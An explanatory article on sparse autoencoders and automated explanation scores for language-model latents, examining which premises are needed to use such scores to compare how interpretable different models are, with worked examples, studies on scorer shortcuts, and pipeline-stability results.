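# Sparse autoencoder and automated-interpretability scores as measures for comparing how interpretable language models are

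## From a score on latents to a claim about a model

Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A common tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the language model's internal state as a short list of active components, many of which a person can name. Researchers score SAEs on how well another language model can explain the components, how closely the SAE rebuilds the original state, and how many components never switch on. They sometimes also use these scores to argue that one language model is more interpretable than another, but that argument needs assumptions beyond the scores themselves.

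### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in interpretability research, the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) has 512 entries. The model that produces the activations is called the subject model.

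Interpreting a layer's neurons one at a time, as if each stood for one thing, mostly fails in language models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An accurate label for this neuron would have to list all four.

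Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation in which a feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, is a direction in the space of activations. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features interfere, so that when one is active, others look slightly active too.

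In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The network can store more features when they are rarer because they are less often active together and so interfere less often. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, and a recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), still identifies open theoretical and empirical questions about superposition in trained networks.

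If the hypothesis is roughly right, the things worth naming are directions, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The review also explains why sparsity helps to find them. In theoretical models, a method that searches for a sparse solution needs a layer width only proportional to the number of active features, while a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of that number.

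### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a cheap, learned version of that search. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it receives. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, write the basic design as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the subject model's activation at one token. The encoder ($W_E$ and $b_E$) maps $x$ to the code $h$, with ReLU setting every negative entry to zero. The decoder ($W_D$ and $b_D$) maps $h$ to $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and each latent has a corresponding column of $W_D$, which is a direction in the subject model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore the constant vector $b_D$ plus a few of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

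Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $h$, so it penalizes codes with many or large entries, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hold the latents' direction vectors at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate.

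The penalty also pulls every positive latent activation towards zero, including those needed for reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by using the older TopK activation function, which keeps the *k* largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The loss then only has to include the reconstruction error.

Three numbers describe the size and sparsity of an SAE. The dictionary size is the number of latents. The expansion factor is the dictionary size divided by the width of the activation. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses an expansion factor of 64 and a TopK limit of 32 for most of its experiments. Pythia-70M has 512-entry activations, so its SAEs have 512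 × 64 = 32,768 latents at this setting, of which 32, or about one in a thousand, are active on any given token. With TopK, L0 equals the limit. With a sparsity penalty, L0 has to be measured. If 20, 30 and 46 latents are active on three tokens, L0 over those tokens is also 32.

SAEs have no standard number of latents. Cunningham and colleagues used an expansion factor of 2 in one of their main comparisons, which would give 1,024 latents at a width of 512. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

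Neither loss measures whether a latent has a describable meaning. Experiments have found that latents often do, but the results are uneven. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents with several alternatives, including single coordinates of the activation, random directions and principal components. The latents were much easier to explain than the alternatives in early layers, but this advantage shrank deeper in the model and was minimal in the final layer.

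### Explaining latents automatically

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the subject model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires. For each latent they interpret, they show an explainer, the open model Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the latent fired, with the activating tokens marked. The explainer writes a short description. A second language model, the scorer, uses that description to predict which of a new set of snippets make the latent fire. The better the predictions match the real activations, the higher the explanation score. Averaging the scores over a sample of latents gives one number for the SAE.

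The method predates its use on SAEs. Paulo and colleagues trace it to 2023 work in which GPT-4 described and scored the individual neurons of GPT-2.

### The inference and its premises

The argument under examination is short: SAEs on model A score better than SAEs on model B, so A is more interpretable.

Most of these scores were designed to evaluate SAEs rather than to compare language models. Karvonen and colleagues state that they designed their metrics to compare different SAEs on the same subject model, and they caution against comparing scores across different models. Paulo and colleagues likewise wanted better comparisons between SAE designs, and a way to notice when an SAE is poor overall. When the subject model is fixed, both SAEs receive the same activations from the same text, so a difference in score must come from the SAEs or from noise in the scoring. Karvonen and colleagues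 could also train their SAEs on the same data in the same order. They note that even in these favourable conditions, explanation scores have often failed to separate one SAE design from another.

Comparing models is a later use, and it takes away the fixed point. The inference then needs six premises:

1. A high score means that a person could understand the latent.
2. The score is stable under arbitrary choices, such as which explainer or which text the researchers picked.
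3. The scored latents stand for the whole activation.
4. The latents belong to the subject model and are not products of the autoencoder.
5. They show what the model learned in training, and not structure that the text already contained.
6. The researchers measured both models under equal conditions.

None of these has to hold perfectly. A method that scores every latent too high by the same amount will still rank two models correctly, but the ranking may be wrong if the error differs between A and B.

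The link between score and understanding may be weaker for some models than for others. Paulo and colleagues give the link some support, finding that language-model judgements correlate with human ones. But Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every "stop" still earns a high score under the original method. They add that this kind of failure gets more severe as SAEs grow and latents become more specific. So if model A yields more specific latents than model B, A's average score may be more inflated.

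Low scores can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, but the text that triggers it is not, and it scored only 0.6 on a test based on the triggering text. A model with many such latents would seem hard to interpret for a reason that has little to do with how well anyone could understand it.

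*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) identifies decisions about the scoring pipeline as the dominant source of variance in explanation scores. Scores from two pipelines may therefore differ because of arbitrary choices unrelated to the subject models.

How well the scored latents represent the activation depends partly on sampling. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, and Karvonen and colleagues scored 1,000, leaving out latents that never fire. A random sample like this can estimate the average score across latents well enough, but it doesn't cover the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. That part, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, belongs to no latent and so never gets a description. An SAE could therefore have very readable latents and miss much of what the subject model represents.

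The premise that the latents belong to the model is harder to check, because an SAE always returns latents of some kind. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe a limiting case in which an SAE has infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could assign a separate latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, with the best possible sparsity, while revealing nothing about how the model organises its information. Real SAEs are far from that limit, but it shows that good numbers can come from the size of the dictionary. The SAE can also be the source of bad numbers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that one encoder shared by all inputs may miss a sparse code that a separate search for each input would find.

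Text poses a different difficulty because it is sparse before any model processes it. Heap and colleagues give the example of "serendipitous", a word that appears only rarely. A latent that fires on one rare word is easy to describe, but a subject model need not have learned anything to produce it, because the input already identifies the word. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs on trained models.

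It is not obvious which conditions should be equal when comparing SAEs trained on different models. Gao and colleagues found that, within one family of models and with the same number of active latents, larger subject models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Using the same dictionary size for both models therefore puts the larger one at a disadvantage. Matching reconstruction error instead gives the larger model a larger dictionary, which also affects explanation scores. In the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, larger dictionaries generally scored higher.

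Scoring neurons directly, without an SAE, helps show which of these problems come from the SAE. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the explain-then-score loop to the neurons of models built in different ways. A model with a TopK limit on its neurons scored 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. A dense model with the same validation loss scored 0.605, and a dense model of the same width scored 0.667. The neurons are part of the subject model, so they can't be artifacts of an autoencoder, and the two dense controls are a serious attempt at a fair comparison. As with SAEs, it remains unclear whether a high score means understanding and how much the score depends on the pipeline.

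### Three senses of "interpretable model"

Even if all six premises held, the word "interpretable" in the conclusion would still be ambiguous. People call a model interpretable when they can describe its units, break its activations down into a few components at a time, or trace its computations from input to output. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish semantic interpretability, recovery of underlying structure, and faithfulness to the model's mechanism. They add usefulness on a task as a fourth outcome and stress that success at one does not imply success at another.

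Explanation scores address the first sense by testing whether a description predicts when a unit fires. With SAEs, the unit is a latent of the second network, so even in this sense, calling the latents the model's units assumes that they belong to the model.

Reconstruction error at a given L0 addresses the second sense. So do explained variance and loss recovered, which measure how much is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Counts of latents that never fire, or that fire nearly all the time, address it less directly by showing how the SAE uses its dictionary. A compact decomposition need not be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues use "decomposability" for a stronger condition, that the meaning of each component should not depend on the values of the others.

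No score in this group measures the third sense. Loss recovered comes closest, because it is computed by running the rest of the subject model on the rebuilt activation, but it shows only that later layers can still use that activation, not how they use it. Tracing a computation takes experiments on particular behaviours. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues started from a latent that fires inside parentheses and predicts the closing one, then worked backwards to the latents in earlier layers that cause it to fire.

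Such interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which editing an activation along a chosen direction changed the model's answer as predicted, but only by activating a pathway that had been dormant before the edit. They ask for controls on reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways before anyone claims to have found the mechanism, and an average over 100 descriptions of latents includes neither.

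## What explanation scores measure

The first premise is that a person could understand a latent with a high explanation score. Whether this is true depends on what the scorer has to do, and researchers give several different tests the same name. A scorer that knows nothing about the latent gets a different score on each test, so 0.7 can be good on one and worthless on another.

### Simulation

The oldest test is simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed for the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage of text, then predicts how strongly the unit fires at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as

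$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the real activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted activation, and bars mark averages over all tokens in all passages. The score runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0. Paulo and colleagues checked this by giving the scorer random explanations, which got a median score of −0.02. Real explanations of the same kind of latents got about 0.3.

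Suppose a latent fires twice in a passage of eight tokens, with activations (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0), and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The means are 1 and 1.25. The numerator is 40 and the denominator is √26 × √87.5, or about 47.7, so *r* is about 0.84. The explanation gets a very high score even though the prediction misses one of the latent's two firings.

Predicting 10 where the real value was 5 did not lower *r*, because correlation does not depend on scale. If the scorer had missed the stronger activation and predicted only the activation of 3, *r* would have been much lower, at 0.42. A simulation score depends mostly on how well the explanation predicts the strongest activations.

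### Detection, fuzzing and AutoInterp

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing, the two alternatives they prefer, take at most a fifth as much. They also argue that the exact activation values matter little, because an SAE latent is zero on nearly all text and most of its variance comes from whether it fires. On this view, a good explanation is a classifier that separates text that makes the latent fire from text that doesn't.

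Detection tests whether an explanation picks out the right passages. The scorer reads the explanation and a few short passages, and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. Fuzzing tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens within a passage. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones the latent fires on, and in others they are not.

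Either test can use balanced accuracy, which for detection is

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{latent fires}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{latent does not fire}]\big)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whatever the mix of passages, but plain accuracy depends on the mix. In an early version of detection (2024), EleutherAI, the research group behind both tests, used 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones per latent. A scorer that always answered yes would have had a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, which makes the two measures equal. Random explanations got a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing.

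*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Its chance level is also 0.5, and AUC equals balanced accuracy when the scorer can only answer yes or no.

The SAEBench score, usually called AutoInterp, is a form of detection with plain accuracy. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, define it as

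$$\text{AutoInterp} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of passages in the test, and an answer is correct if the scorer's yes or no matches whether the latent fires. In their setup $M$ is 14. Two of the passages come from the latent's strongest activations, two more come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. A rare latent will hardly ever fire on the random ten, so a scorer that answers no to everything gets 10/14, or about 0.71. An AutoInterp score of 0.80 is only 30% of the way from that floor to a perfect score. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 is 60% of the way from its own floor.

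### Purity

Purity reverses the roles used in detection, where the latent's activations determine which passages count as positive and the scorer has to identify them. For purity, the scorer first labels passages of ordinary text 0, 1 or 2 according to how well they fit the concept. The score then measures how well the latent's activations rank the fitting passages above the rest, using average precision. This is computed by sorting the passages from strongest to weakest activation, taking the share of passages so far that fit at each fitting passage, and averaging those shares. If the first, second and fourth of five sorted passages fit, average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92.

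The purity expected by chance depends on the concept. If the activations ranked the passages at random, average precision would be close to the share of all passages that fit the concept. A concept as broad as "punctuation" fits most passages, so its purity would be high even if the ranking were random.

### When the scores disagree

The scores are correlated but far from interchangeable. Across 800 explanations of latents in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation.

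For example, one latent with the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from other marked text, while simulation required it to predict which parts of a link the latent would fire on, and the explanation didn't help with that. Another latent fires on "is" in certain formal sentences, and its explanation was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, because the explanation described the right tokens but was too vague about the sentences they appear in.

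The best direct support for the first premise is a comparison with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted passages, using 700 passages in all. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The scores therefore track human ratings, but loosely enough to allow many individual exceptions. The ratings also wouldn't reveal that an explanation is too broad, because a broad explanation can match every passage a rater sees.

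### Which passages go into the test

Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a small random sample would contain almost no activations to predict. Simulation scoring usually solves this with a "top-and-random" set. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the set used for the GPT-2 neurons as five passages with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues instead sample activating passages from the whole range of strengths, taking ten from each tenth of the range.

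Scoring a latent only on the examples that activate it most strongly makes it look more interpretable than it is, because those examples are usually the most coherent. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what the latent seems to represent, and that scorers do worse on them. The effect is larger if the explainer was also given only strongly activating examples, because its description is then based on the same kind of examples used to test it.

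Paulo and colleagues show this with a latent for the word "buffer". Given only top examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. When tested on the whole range, the narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. Testing on top examples alone would probably have missed the problem, because the narrow description fits them.

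On average the difference is smaller, with a median fuzzing score of 0.73 for explanations from top examples and 0.77 for explanations from the whole range. For some latents, explanations from top examples score higher. One latent fires on descriptions of food and leftovers, and the explainer identified that pattern from the top examples (0.89 on both tests). Given a sample from the whole range, the explainer produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

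The random passages cause a different problem because they are too easy. In the earlier example, the latent activates on "stop" after "don't" or "can't". To catch an explanation that covers every "stop", the test needs passages with "stop" in other contexts, and a handful of random passages will rarely include one. For this reason, EleutherAI describes simulation as biased towards recall, meaning that it penalises explanations that miss real activations much more reliably than explanations that are too broad. Detection with random negatives has the same weakness. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the negatives from passages that activate similar latents, and they cite work in which many current explanations failed to distinguish similar latents.

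### A score belongs to a latent, an explanation and a scorer

The "buffer" and food latents each received two quite different scores, although the latents hadn't changed. A score depends on the latent, the particular explanation of it, and the scorer. A low score can mean that the latent has no simple pattern, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the scorer couldn't apply a correct description. A high score is a bit more informative, since at least one explanation worked for at least one scorer on the test passages.

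When the latents come from two different language models, using the same explainer and scorer for both doesn't fully cancel their influence on the scores. For example, a scorer that is bad at reading Python will lower the average score of whichever model has more latents for code, even if a programmer would find those latents clear. The explainer's size also affects scores, and may not affect them equally for both models.

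### Latents that fire on a single word

Some latents get a high score because there is so little to explain. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "plus" in every sentence they print, such as one about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs". Its simulation score is 0.73, far above the typical 0.3. Its explanation lists logical operators, conjunctions, contrast and comparison but not the word "plus", yet this was enough for the scorer to pick the obvious token in each sentence.

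Even with a perfect explanation of this latent, a person would learn only that the model registers the word "plus". As with "serendipitous" in the earlier example, they could already see that word in the input. A latent that fires on "plus" only when the writer is adding up costs would reveal more about what the model has learned, but it would be harder to describe and would probably score lower.

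EleutherAI tried to count latents that respond to single tokens regardless of context. They selected latents for which 20 or fewer different tokens made up the top 80% of activations, then placed those tokens among 19 random ones to see whether the latent still fired. In the earlier layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of latents did. (Heap and colleagues approach the same issue with token entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are that make a latent fire.)

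A model whose latents mostly detect single words could therefore outscore one whose latents track grammar or topic, and most people would consider that ranking backwards. How often this happens is unclear. If single-word latents largely determined average scores, early layers should score best, but Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B. Paulo and colleagues used a different subject model and SAE from those in EleutherAI's count, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the number of single-word latents isn't enough to predict an average score.

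### High scores for wrong explanations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the first premise directly on GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6%) whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and checked whether the explanation covered it.

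The neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired (recall). One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence and did fire on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, and F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score among these neurons. Some of that lack of correlation is to be expected, because all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1. The low precision and recall are a more serious problem, because they occurred in explanations with high simulation scores.

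Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation correctly predicts that the neuron fires in the five top passages, since they all contain "2000". The error only shows up if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

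Their other test checked whether neurons have the causal effects their explanations imply. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model that works correctly continues with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on groups of neurons for several tasks, including verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so effective neurons existed, but choosing neurons by their explanations missed them.

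These results are about neurons and a 2023 explainer, so they don't show that explanations of SAE latents are equally bad. In its summary of the original work, OpenAI had warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

Newer evidence on SAEs is similar but less dramatic. EleutherAI had a language model write ten new passages from each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the passages did not activate the latent. Some of these failures may have come from the language model rather than the explanation, since the model had to both understand the explanation and write text to match it.

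Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three subject models and compared each SAE's AutoInterp score with how well it could steer its model, meaning how well adding a latent's direction to the activations pushed the output towards the latent's concept. The rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher AutoInterp score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Among latents chosen for their large effect on the model's next-token predictions, the agreement fell to about zero. The score is therefore a poor guide to what a latent does inside the model. This doesn't directly refute the first premise, because a person can understand when a latent fires without being able to steer with it.

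### Scoring without reading the explanation

Chen found that on several public datasets, a simple rule can get a high score without using the explanation or the text. This casts doubt on an assumption behind all of these criticisms, that a high score at least shows that the scorer used the explanation.

The main data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE latents with their explanations and scoring runs. Chen took 500 random latents from one layer of GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, almost all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each activating passage is a 17-token window cut around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. The ninth token is therefore marked in nearly all activating passages and almost none of the others. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token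 is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had the explanation.

The 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on the non-activating passages had been in random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A rule that only counts the marks avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where they are. It scores 0.969, as non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9.

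The cue varies between pipelines. Delphi, Paulo and colleagues' library, no longer centres its windows by default, but it always marks the same position in a non-activating passage. A rule that answers "no" whenever that position is marked scores 0.978 on passages Chen built with the library's code. SAEBench centres its windows but shows them to the scorer without marks, so rules that rely on marks can't be used there.

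Simulation has a related problem with top-and-random sets. In OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's five top passages come first in the file. Predicting "active" for every token in the first five passages and "inactive" for the rest gets a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, made with the explanations, got 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this trick. What the comparison shows is how much of the score comes from separating active passages from inactive ones, with no skill at finding the right token. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

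$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

The first part comes from ranking tokens correctly within each passage, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average. The second comes from predicting the passage averages correctly, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted averages. $B$ is the share of variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each passage's true average for all of its tokens would score exactly $\sqrt{B}$, which was 0.288 for these neurons, well above GPT-4's score.

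To test whether a scorer can do better than this on clean data, Chen cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 of the GPT-2 small latents, with the peak at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score was 0.331, of which about 0.285 came from ranking tokens inside passages. As a control, Chen shuffled the explanations among latents, and the score fell to 0.013. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both scorers were using the explanations. The gap between 0.331 and 0.194, on the same latents, explanations and windows, also shows how much a score can depend on the scorer.

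The 0.979 does not show that the stored scores on Neuronpedia are fake. In the cases Chen found where the centre cue pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. Each of three scorers had 11 activating passages with no mark in the centre, and they correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. They also correctly rejected all five non-activating passages with a mark in the centre. This is weak evidence, because it covers only 16 passages per scorer. It is less clear whether the language models used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on latents for which counting marks also worked well, which could mean that they used this cue or that some latents are easier by any method.

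Using a test fixed in advance, Chen also found no evidence that the cue changed how the latents ranked. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the clean windows, and of 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always predicts the centre token. However, the test used one scorer and 49 latents, and in simulations it only detected a problem once the cue supplied around 60% of the ranking, so it could have missed moderate reordering.

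Jev scored lower on the clean windows for 44 of the 49 latents, and its average was 0.331, compared with 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows. The clean windows were also longer and contained a larger share of random text, so the cue may not explain the whole difference.

### What a cue does to a comparison of models

A cue inflates the scores of both models but, like any other scoring error, it biases their ranking only if it is stronger for one than for the other. This can happen even when both models go through the same pipeline, because a cue's strength depends on how the latents fire. Suppose a latent is scored on 25 windows of 17 tokens, as on Neuronpedia, and 20 of them are activating. A scorer that predicts activation on the centre token of every window, and nowhere else, gets a simulation score of 0.89 if the latent fires only on the centre token of each activating window, always equally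 strongly. It gets 0 if the latent fires evenly across each activating window. So if the scorer uses the centre cue at all, a model whose latents fire on single tokens gains more from it than a model whose latents stay on for whole sentences. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is between two real models.

Stored scores from different pipelines are an even worse basis for comparison. In Chen's sample from Neuronpedia, the average fuzzing score is 0.838 for GPT-2 small and 0.794 for Gemma 2 2B. However, the Gemma windows are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere in them, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them, compared with 0.979 for GPT-2. The Gemma figure also comes from only 12 latents. Scoring shuffled explanations would be an easy first check. If they scored higher for one model than for the other, part of the gap between the models would be unrelated to how well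 the explanations fit.

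## How much explanation scores depend on the explainer, the text and the sample

The second premise is that a score stays about the same when researchers change arbitrary choices, such as the explainer or the text. Several teams have tested this while keeping the subject model and the SAE fixed.

### Larger explainers and scorers

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues had different explainers describe latents from Gemma 2 9B. Explanations by Llama 3.1 70B got a median fuzzing score of 0.76, against 0.70 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger explainer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 0.75, as did people, who explained 100 of the latents. People did better on simulation (0.36, against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B), so the language models' explanations may have left out something that helps predict the exact activations.

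The scorer matters about as much. With the explanations held fixed, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 when Llama 8B was the scorer and 0.76 when either Llama 70B or Claude was. Scores on simulation, a harder task, rose from 0.26 with Llama 8B to 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude.

Other choices made less difference. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 examples gave 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step left the median at 0.76.

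An effect of 0.06 can be as large as the difference between two subject models. In the same work, the median fuzzing score was 0.81 for the residual-stream SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for the larger of the two SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. If one team had scored the Llama SAE with a weak explainer and another had scored the Gemma SAE with a strong one, the gap could have disappeared.

These explainers and scorers are all 2024 models. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to how SAEs are trained, scores 128 latents per SAE with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across training methods. This is good evidence that the two scorers mostly agree on which latents are easier to explain. It doesn't show that they give the same average score, because the correlation would be 1 even if GPT-5 scored every latent exactly 0.1 higher than GPT-5-mini.

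### An experiment on four pipeline choices

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compared several of these effects in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. Their subject models were Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. For most of the experiments they used one SAE per model, with an average L0 of 160, and changed one choice at a time:

- The corpus was the Pile (a mixed collection of text, also used to train both SAEs), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub.
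- The draw was one of five random sets of ten passages, taken from the 100 passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

Changing the corpus or the sample also meant writing a new explanation. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The target for each experiment was about 250 latents, scored on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

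To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from lasting differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same latent. An ICC of 1 means every latent keeps its score under all conditions, while an ICC of 0 means knowing which latent is being scored does not help predict the score. By the convention they follow, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero because the calculation subtracts the variance expected from noise.

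| What changes | Subject model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
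| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

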